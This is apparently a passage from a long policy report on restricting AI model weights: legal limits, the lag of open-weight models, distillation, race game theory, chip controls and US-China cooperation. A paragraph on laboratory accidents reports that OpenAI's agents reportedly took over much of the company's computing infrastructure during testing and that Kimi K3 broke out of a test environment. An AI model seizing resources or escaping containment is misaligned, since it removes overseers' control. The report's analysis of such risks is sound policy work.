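Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, while nobody can read weights. However, researchers do share weights to exchange knowledge, and a language model's weights partly reflect its developer's choices about what it should and shouldn't say. A court could also follow the DVD case and accept that weights have some protection, but allow a narrow rule against a dangerous function such as designing a virus. Such a rule would be much easier to defend than one based on a model's political opinions.

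A legal challenge also needs a plaintiff with standing, meaning a direct enough injury to sue. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi discusses who outside the laboratories would have it. Legion LegalTech, a customer, has sued, though its lawsuit rests partly on the narrower claim that Commerce exceeded its powers under the statute. A developer that the government had forbidden to publish weights would have a more direct injury than a customer.

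Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections even before it is settled whether they apply. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which requires a censor to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove there that the film is unprotected. The June letter to Anthropic had none of these safeguards. The American AI Security Act provides for a quick decision, since a developer may release its model if the NSA misses its deadline.

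This safeguard has a serious drawback for open weights, because if the NSA finds a danger after its deadline, the model may already be on people's computers. A law covering open models would need enough trained reviewers to meet the deadline, or a quick way for the government to ask a judge for more time.

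## How long restriction can keep a capability out of general reach

Even a review that meets its deadline and survives in court only delays a capability's spread, because other developers keep working and some publish their weights. The benefit to a government therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and how much defenders can do in that time.

### Why old capabilities get cheaper

Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of building the world's best model keeps rising, because the leading companies use more chips and data each time. But once one company has reached a certain level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Researchers find training methods that need less computation, chips improve, and later developers don't have to repeat failed experiments. According to Toner, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster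 can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Restriction can keep working when it targets the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at the time. Only a few companies can afford to build them, so a government can watch the largest computing clusters. Restricting a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage, gets harder because more people can afford it every year. The capability also stays just as dangerous after better models appear. Terrorists need only a fixed capability, so Toner expects restriction to fail against them in the long run.

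Toner asks readers to imagine that engineers needed less and less uranium to build a nuclear weapon. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but Toner thinks AI is doing so.

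### Illustration 1: a capability that first costs $100 million

Suppose a company spends $100 million, roughly what Howard thought GPT-4 had cost, to train the first model with some dangerous ability. If the cost of matching that ability falls by two-thirds each year, it will be $100 million divided by 3ⁿ after n years, or about $1.2 million after four.

Two rough checks suggest that threefold is a reasonable rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 computing operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2025, took a fifth as many and scored far higher on Epoch's index of general ability, 146 against 126. Training computation therefore fell fivefold in 33 months, or about 1.8-fold a year. The rate should be higher for a model only as good as GPT-4, since it would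 need less computation than DeepSeek-V3.2.

The price of using a model has fallen faster. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites Mozilla's estimate that the price of GPT-4-quality output fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in three years. That is about a 3.7-fold drop each year, but it reflects cheaper operation and price competition as well as any savings in training.

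| Years after first appearance | Cost falls 1.8-fold a year | Threefold | 3.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $31 million | $11 million | $7.3 million |
| 4 | $9.5 million | $1.2 million | $0.5 million |

After four years, the ability is still too expensive for most criminals at the slowest of these rates, but a small company could afford it at the other two.

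Once a developer publishes the weights of a model with a given capability, users pay only to run it, which costs very little. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost roughly $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The falling cost of training would therefore determine how long restriction could last only if nobody published weights. In practice the limit is usually the frontier lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first in an open-weight one.

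### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers calculate the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that this lag does not measure the distance to today's best closed model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched the score of 51 that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

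The lag also grows between releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private.

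Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a slightly wider lag of four months since January. Mozilla measured the lag by how long tasks would take a human expert, and found it to be 4.4 months. It also calculated that open models were improving faster than closed ones, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports. However, Mozilla promotes open models, and Epoch's figures don't show the gap narrowing, as it would if open models were improving faster.

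Tests of cyberattack skills are more relevant to misuse. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. It found that the lag had fallen to between 4 and 7 months, from 6 to 10 in 2025. CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on both general and cyber skills. Its later estimate for GLM-5.3 appears in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch's index. The security firm Lyptus Research measured the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

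| Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General benchmarks | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General benchmarks | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | Leading models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General skills | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
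| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Length of cyber tasks | Open models in general | 5.7 months |

### Why Kimi K3 looked level on one test and far behind on another

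Before the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, American policymakers had relied on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports. Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up at building web pages. People comparing pages built by different models preferred its pages to those of every closed rival, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But it solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, an expert mathematics test, and trailed the best closed models there by a wide margin.

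Kimi K3 also trailed the best closed models in cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether it could write attacks exploiting 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It earned 32% of the available score, more than GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never managed the most serious result, running code of its own choice on the target, which the best closed models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times.

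One reason for the difference is that an attack fails if any necessary step fails, while a web page can have small faults and still please people. Suppose, as a simplification, that all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one try at each. A model that succeeded at 98.5% of steps would complete the attack about six times in ten, and one that succeeded at 93% would do so only about once in ten. A fairly small difference in skill can therefore decide whether a model is useful to an attacker.

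Developers can also train for popular benchmarks. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thinks the model probably does better on benchmarks than in practice, and guesses that it is about six months behind overall. Once a test becomes too easy, all good models score near the top and the gap seems to disappear, which is why Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks to compare models from different years.

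Cyber skills don't always lag more than general ones. CAISI found that they lagged less in GLM-5.2, and its developer, Z.ai, improved them further in GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws. But it completed only three of 13 longer attack scenarios set by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar assessment. A government worried about attacks on power grids would learn more from the longer scenarios than from any general index.

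A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. Lyptus found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which happens to match its estimate of the lag. Open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger difference in ability. For people preparing a defence, though, the lag in months matters more, because it is how long they have to prepare.

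Kimi K3 needs data-centre hardware, so most of its users have to rent chips. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer chips match frontier performance within a year. A criminal who uses only his own computer may therefore have to wait about a year to match frontier performance, but one willing to rent chips could start much sooner.

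### How much distillation shortens the lag

In July, Anthropic published Amodei's reply to the open-weights letter. He argues that distillation, which needs far less computing power than training from scratch, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. If he is right, closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting customers who collect outputs on a large scale. But he does not estimate how long the lag would be without distillation, and his company would benefit from a crackdown on it.

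Kimi K3 offers some evidence for his view. thezvi calls it "somewhat distilled" and thinks Moonshot is further behind in pre-training than in the later stages, where a developer can most easily copy another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may also explain the model's weakness in cyberattacks. This is plausible because a distilled model learns only from the answers it gets, and the leading services block many requests to write attacks.

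GLM-5.3 fits this explanation less well. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for Claude Mythos. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Z.ai would have found it hard to copy directly. Z.ai may instead have trained GLM-5.3 on outputs from GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month with a similar jump in cyber skills and was available to ordinary customers.

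According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stages after pre-training. Post-training can include distillation, practice on tasks that a computer can mark, or both. The statement doesn't show how much of each Z.ai used.

Either way, the improvement took only about two months and started from a model that anyone could already download. Toner had warned that this kind of advance, a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking, could undermine her own strategy. Blocking distillation would not prevent such an advance.

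### Illustration 2: eight months of exposure

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. The buffer is longer than the frontier lag if the forecast comes before the first closed model has the capability.

Society can gain more time to prepare either by slowing a capability's spread, for example by keeping a new model private for a time, or by forecasting the capability earlier. Companies can test how much their models help novices with biological work. When she was writing, Toner thought such tests already gave clear warning of models that could help amateurs make known viruses.

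Suppose that the warning comes 4 months before the first closed model has the capability, and that an open-weight model has it 6 months after that. The buffer is 10 months. If the defence takes 18 months and work begins at the warning, society is exposed for the remaining 8. In general:

exposure = time to build the defence − warning time − frontier lag

There is no exposure if the buffer is longer than the work on the defence takes. Otherwise, each month that a restriction delays the open-weight model shortens the exposure by a month, as does getting the warning a month earlier or finishing the defence a month sooner.

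Society would be exposed for 10 months if the lag were 4 months, as CAISI estimates for GLM-5.3, and for 7 months if it were 7, Barry's upper figure. The time needed for the defence makes a bigger difference. A software repair that takes three months would be ready long before the open-weight model, so further delay would add nothing. A defence against the engineered viruses that worry Amodei might take three years, which would leave society exposed for 26 months.

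In practice, defences start working at different times, and a hospital that repairs its software early is safer sooner. Attackers may also get past a closed model's safeguards before any open-weight model has the capability. The calculation is useful mainly for comparing measures.

Forecasts of how quickly a capability will spread can also be wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Kimi K3 arrived in July 2026. It was weaker at cyberattacks than the headlines suggested, but GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Anyone who had planned a defence around the analysts' date would have had about half a year less to prepare than they expected.

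### Whether a few months are worth buying

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had advanced so far that restricting Claude Mythos no longer made much difference. This was premature, because the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models from before the April jump in cyber skills. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would soon repeat that jump. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to doing so.

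The head start had lasted about four months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during the restricted release. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. Still, defenders could not have started searching so early if Anthropic had kept the model to itself, and attackers could have used it to search too if Anthropic had published the weights.

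A delay of a few months helps most when the defence is nearly ready. In the second illustration, if a serious attack is equally likely in every exposed month, a two-month delay removes a quarter of the expected harm. In the three-year case it removes only about 8%. For a danger as grave as a pandemic, even an 8% reduction could justify a delay with few drawbacks, but the main effort would have to go into building the defence faster. The delay only postpones the attacks if nobody is building a defence.

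The burden a delay imposes matters as much as its length. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks for extra safety testing, which imposed little burden and needed no new law. Holding back the same capability for ten years would require a government to monitor more and more people, as in Toner's uranium example. Toner therefore supports short, targeted delays and opposes indefinite nonproliferation. She adds that many people who argue for nonproliferation turn out, when pressed, to want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

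Toner's argument does not cover loss of control, where she is much less confident that adaptation would work. Restriction has a better chance there in one respect, because it would target the most capable systems, at the frontier. Even against misuse, she doubts adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

A restriction gives defenders more time only if it also delays open-weight models. The American government's measures of June 2026 held back only closed models, and Moonshot and Z.ai released the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 within the next two months. If a restriction delays defenders' access to closed models but not the release of open-weight models, defenders have less time to use the better tools.

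## Whether restriction gives the lead to rivals and criminals

Opponents of restriction warn that a country that limits its own developers gives its lead to someone more dangerous. While Washington held back American models in June 2026, Chinese companies kept publishing theirs. President Trump told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, according to AI Central's *The Undercut*. The leading laboratories used to make the same argument. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, recall that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum that they couldn't slow down because China would not. Amodei has since called for binding tests.

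The argument has four premises:

1. A restriction binds only those who obey it.
2. Those who don't obey it keep developing AI.
3. Whoever leads in AI gains power over the others.
4. Losing the lead does more harm than the restriction prevents.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should oppose restriction. But people apply the argument to rival states, to criminals and terrorists, and to careless companies, and the premises don't hold equally well for each.

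### States, criminals and careless companies

The argument is strongest when the rival is a state. American law doesn't apply to a laboratory in Beijing, China has the engineers and money to continue developing AI, and a government with the best models might gain an advantage in war, espionage and trade. The last premise is the hardest to judge, because judging it means weighing a rival's lead against accidents and attacks that may never happen.

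Criminals mostly want access to a capable model and don't need to lead in developing one. Hardly any gangs can train a frontier model, so criminals use models that companies have put online, published or failed to secure. Restrictions can therefore hinder even criminals who ignore the law, as long as the companies comply.

Criminals have little reason to care which country leads in AI. A gang that breaks into hospitals through unpatched software needs a model good enough for that job, whether it is American or Chinese. A change of leader would help the gang only if companies in the new leading country published more of their models. Chinese companies do publish more, and the security firm CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

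A restriction may also take tools away from defenders, as the June order on Anthropic's models did. This is the better objection about criminals, and it is a reason to exempt defenders whether or not any country is ahead in AI.

If one laboratory pauses by itself, its customers may go to a competitor that spends less on safety. A law binds careless companies too, and it removes the competitor's advantage if it covers every company in the market, including foreign ones that want to sell there. This version of the argument supports compulsory rules over voluntary restraint. Its one large gap is a model that anyone can download from a foreign developer with no business in the country.

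### The race as a game

Game theory can show when two rival states would both hold back. Suppose each can hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they take on the expense and danger without getting ahead. A state that holds back while the other races gets 0. Whether both hold back then depends on the payoff to a state that races alone.

| One country's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
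|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if a lone lead is worth 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if a lone lead is worth 2 | 2 | 1 |

If leading alone is worth 4, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise not to race can't solve it because each side gains by breaking the promise.

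The payoff from leading alone might be only 2 if the technology endangers its owner, for example because the strongest models escape their developer's control. Each country would then do better to show restraint if its rival did, so mutual restraint would be stable. Mutual racing would also be stable, because stopping alone would reduce a country's payoff from 1 to 0.

In this second game, called a stag hunt, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let p be the probability that the other restrains. The average payoff is 3p for restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing, so restraint is better whenever p is above one half. In the first game, the average payoff for racing is 1 + 3p, which is more than the 3p for restraint however likely the rival is to restrain.

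In the stag hunt, inspections therefore only need to reassure each side that the other has stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone must also punish a lone racer by more than 1, so that it no longer gains by cheating.

The punishment can come from later rounds. Suppose both countries restrain until one cheats, and race in every round after that. A country that cheats gets 4 once and then 1 per round, while each gets 3 per round if both keep restraining. Neither gains by cheating if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This works only if the countries can detect cheating and the first country to cheat doesn't win so decisively that no later round matters.

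The payoffs are invented, and a catastrophe that harmed both countries would change several of them. If a second country joining the race made disaster so likely that the payoff from both racing was −1, a country facing a rival's lone lead worth 2 would do better to hold back than to race.

### Which game the evidence fits

How long a lead lasts is one clue to its value. Chinese open-weight models have recently matched closed American ones after about four to seven months on most measures, so being first has not prevented others from reaching the same level. That suggests the value of a lead is closer to 2 than to 4. Automated AI research could make a lead more valuable if the first country to achieve it pulled further ahead every month.

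Accidents inside laboratories help show whether strong models endanger their owners. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reportedly took over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure during testing. Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Ding and Anderson. These cases suggest a stag hunt, but the damage has been too small to make a government give up a military advantage.

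China's chip policy doesn't clearly show whether it is racing to build artificial general intelligence. After the United States allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged the country's laboratories from buying it, even though it outperformed the Chinese chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China is not racing, since a country that wanted the best models above all else would take the better chip. But China may also be accepting slower progress now to build an independent chip industry, which would make sense in a long race. A government would give stronger evidence of restraint by opening its largest data centres to inspection, or by slowing a training run after its rival did.

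Graylin and Rosenwasser are more convincing when they reject the idea that China develops AI without rules. Every AI service for the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before it launches, and more than 700 large models had registered by the end of 2025. This review has not stopped the industry from growing. It also didn't stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, whose attack skills are close to those of Claude Mythos Preview, so the review requirement is weak evidence that China would hold back a dangerous capability.

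Talk about an AI race can help cause one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such rhetoric may encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. An article on Just Security raises a similar concern about treating open-source AI as a form of national power. In the stag hunt, leaders who keep saying that the other side will never stop lower everyone's estimate of p, and once it falls below one half, racing becomes the sensible choice. Better rhetoric would change little in the prisoner's dilemma.

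### OpenRouter before and after June

Some of the best public evidence on whether restriction drives customers to rivals comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many companies' models and counts the tokens each processes. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026.

Most of the shift to Chinese models came before the government acted on 12 June. Chinese models had held more than 30% of OpenRouter traffic every week since 8 February, up from an average of 11% the year before (The Decoder, *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*). By mid-July they had reached 58% of the tokens that American firms used (Fortune, 2026). Later figures are available for August (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*) and November (Yicai Global, 2026, *Chinese LLMs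 Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*).

| Period | Measure | Share of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Chinese open-weight models, all customers | Under 2% | Graylin and Rosenwasser |
| 2025 | Chinese models, average | 11% | The Decoder |
| 8 February to early July 2026 | Chinese models | Over 30% every week, 46% at the peak | The Decoder |
| Mid-July 2026 | Chinese models, American firms only | 58% | Fortune |
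| August 2026 | Open-weight models, mostly Chinese, American requests only | 60% | Uren |
| Week to 22 November 2026 | Six leading Chinese models, all customers | 53% | Calculated from Yicai Global |

The rise from 46% to 58% may not be an effect of the June order. The two figures may not cover the same customers, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, which gave people another reason to switch. AI Central asserts that American firms' use of Chinese models surged while Claude Fable 5 was offline, but gives no number for those 18 days. A better test would be to compare companies that had relied on Fable 5 with similar companies that had not, and check whether the first group stayed away after the model returned.

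Price explains much of the longer trend. An OpenRouter employee said Chinese open models were 60–90% cheaper than American ones, and the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save millions. Companies were already switching before the order, which probably added the fear of losing access overnight as a second motive.

Token share is also a poor measure of leadership. OpenRouter's data exclude developers' own services and models that firms run privately, and cheap models attract bulk work. If Chinese models processed twice as many tokens as American ones but were 60–90% cheaper per token, American developers would still earn 56–83% of the two groups' combined revenue.

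Use of American models has also grown, even as American companies lose share of a very fast-growing market. In the November week, the three American models in OpenRouter's top nine processed 19.21 trillion tokens. In a comparable week a year earlier, all models on the platform together processed 7.18 trillion.

### The House report on Chinese models

Concern in Congress is more about which models American companies depend on than about who has the best one. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China published a joint report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that this use is often hard to track. For example, Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, and Anysphere built the coding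 model for its Cursor tool on a version of Kimi.

The committees call this a deliberate Chinese strategy. They say that state funds and subsidised computing power help developers bear heavy losses while winning customers, and that stricter licences for large commercial users show the next phase has begun.

The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The committees think AI models will be harder to remove because people can rename them and build them into other products.

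In one respect, though, a downloaded model creates less dependence than a closed one. If Beijing stops a company from publishing the next version, the copy on an American server keeps working, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access in June. The greater risk is losing updates and better successors, and the committees say that replacing a model can take months.

The report is less persuasive on hidden dangers. Uren calls it "a bit handwavy" because it warns of problems that ordinary tests might miss, and any AI model could have such problems. He is reassured that DoorDash, the third company the committees examined, treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

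The committees also cite attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case is good evidence that open weights can help criminals, but it has little to do with American dependence, because the attacker would still have the same tool if every American company stopped using DeepSeek.

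### Bans, disclosure and American alternatives

The report's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. That is much narrower than banning all American companies from using them. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that nearly 200 start-ups have told the government they can't afford closed frontier models, and that the founder of one predicted hundreds of companies would "instantly die".

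The administration has considered a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials have also threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that copy American models through distillation, but had not imposed any when that article appeared in November. Disclosure would help customers and investigators learn where the models run. It might also embarrass the government, since one federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

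Bans or disclosure could reduce a Chinese laboratory's sales in the United States, but they would not slow its research, and American companies would have to pay more or use weaker models. Uren therefore prefers the committees' proposal for a national open-weight programme. The government would provide computing power and shared testing, federal agencies would buy the resulting models, and developers would get lawful access to American frontier models for training. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic would hate giving that access, because it amounts to legal domestic distillation. Congress was already advancing a bill in September to promote American open-source models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

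A good American open-weight model would reduce dependence on China without forcing anyone to give up a cheap model. But Chinese laboratories and criminals could download it too. The programme would suit models below a danger threshold, because the United States loses little by sharing them, but above that threshold it would conflict with nonproliferation.

### What chip controls can do

Chip export controls are the main exception to the premise that a restriction binds only those who obey it. They don't require Chinese laboratories to agree, because the law binds the few companies that make and sell the chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) argues that controls on chips, memory and the networks that link them can raise China's costs and delay its frontier models.

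The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip export rules. In November 2026, the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Commerce Department moved on 16 November to limit the chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Without such a rule, a laboratory that can't import a chip can use one in another country.

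Chinese developers seem to be short of computing power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that their largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI used about as much for GPT-4, but Chinese developers now get far better models from that amount, which shows the limits of export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes such gains to more efficient algorithms and model designs.

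Graylin and Rosenwasser call the controls a cautionary tale. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed after three years of tightening, and they think the pressure may have pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. But the narrowing doesn't prove the controls failed, because the gap might have narrowed faster without them. Another article in Just Security argues more moderately that controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads.

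Export controls do little to stop a criminal who only wants to run an existing model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

Chip controls can also make restriction at home safer by lengthening a country's lead. If a rival is four months behind, a government can spend three months testing a new model and still be ahead. But it can't do this for every model unless the lead grows back in between. The lead also doesn't make the country any safer if all of it goes to faster development instead of testing.

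### Beijing's own limits

China may also restrict its own models. Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, discusses the report in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. He noted that Beijing already had the power to block open releases and that its decision not to use that power suggested officials were not yet worried enough.

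On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights or unpublished training methods of a large model that passed any of three thresholds: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures. By 20 October no Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations, but Kimi K3 and three others had passed 2 trillion parameters.

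The draft would still leave most routes to Chinese models open. It exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that foreigners could keep using Chinese models online and that open-source exports could get automatic licences. Days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a new registration process for releasing models openly, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal.

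Some Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of their newest models before release. By then, American companies had been restricting their most capable cyber models for months. The sequence resembles the mutual restraint of the stag hunt, but the Chinese companies also faced pressure from their own government, and a company can earn more from a model it doesn't give away.

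If Beijing does limit open releases, American restrictions on the same capabilities would stay effective longer, and criminals would wait longer for a model they can run themselves. The limits would do much less to ease American military concerns, because export rules govern only what leaves China, and the Chinese army could still use everything that Chinese laboratories build.

### Cooperation against criminals

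The US and Chinese governments have more reason to cooperate against criminals than to limit each other. An attack on a power grid or a bank could hit either country, and neither gains a military lead by arming the attacker. China's commerce ministry cited the danger that non-state actors would use AI against infrastructure. In September, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

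In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, suggests that the two governments could start with common guidelines on which cyber, chemical and biological requests models should refuse. Without them, criminals will look for the most permissive model in either country, which he calls "safety arbitrage". He also wants the governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, and to set up a hotline in case an attacker makes an attack on one country look like the other's work.

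His colleague Michael O'Hanlon supports these ideas but doubts they will be enough. Computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control easier to check. He expects cooperation to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against one another. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the same dialogue, recommends small steps on specific dangers, such as matching safeguards on chemical and biological outputs, to build trust before each side takes on more.

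Open-weight models remove part of the verification problem. Either government can download the other's published models and test them without asking permission, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3. Neither government can do that with a secret military model, which is another reason to start with criminals.

As a first step, the US and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether the agreement defines an incident and who would be at each end of the line. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A hotline requires much less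 trust than a treaty and could still keep the two countries from blaming each other for a criminal's attack.

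## How much danger open weights add, and what can reduce it before release

How far a government should go to keep a model away from criminals depends on the marginal risk of releasing it, which is the danger the release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. Forgers had Photoshop before image generators existed, and virology papers were online before chatbots could explain them.

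### Estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but they still found considerable risk in one of the two cases they worked through.

An analyst starts by naming the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then establishes how much of this harm happens without open models and which defences already limit it, before looking for evidence that open models make it worse. The next step is to assess how easily defenders could respond, perhaps with the same models. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that defenders will keep getting good tools.
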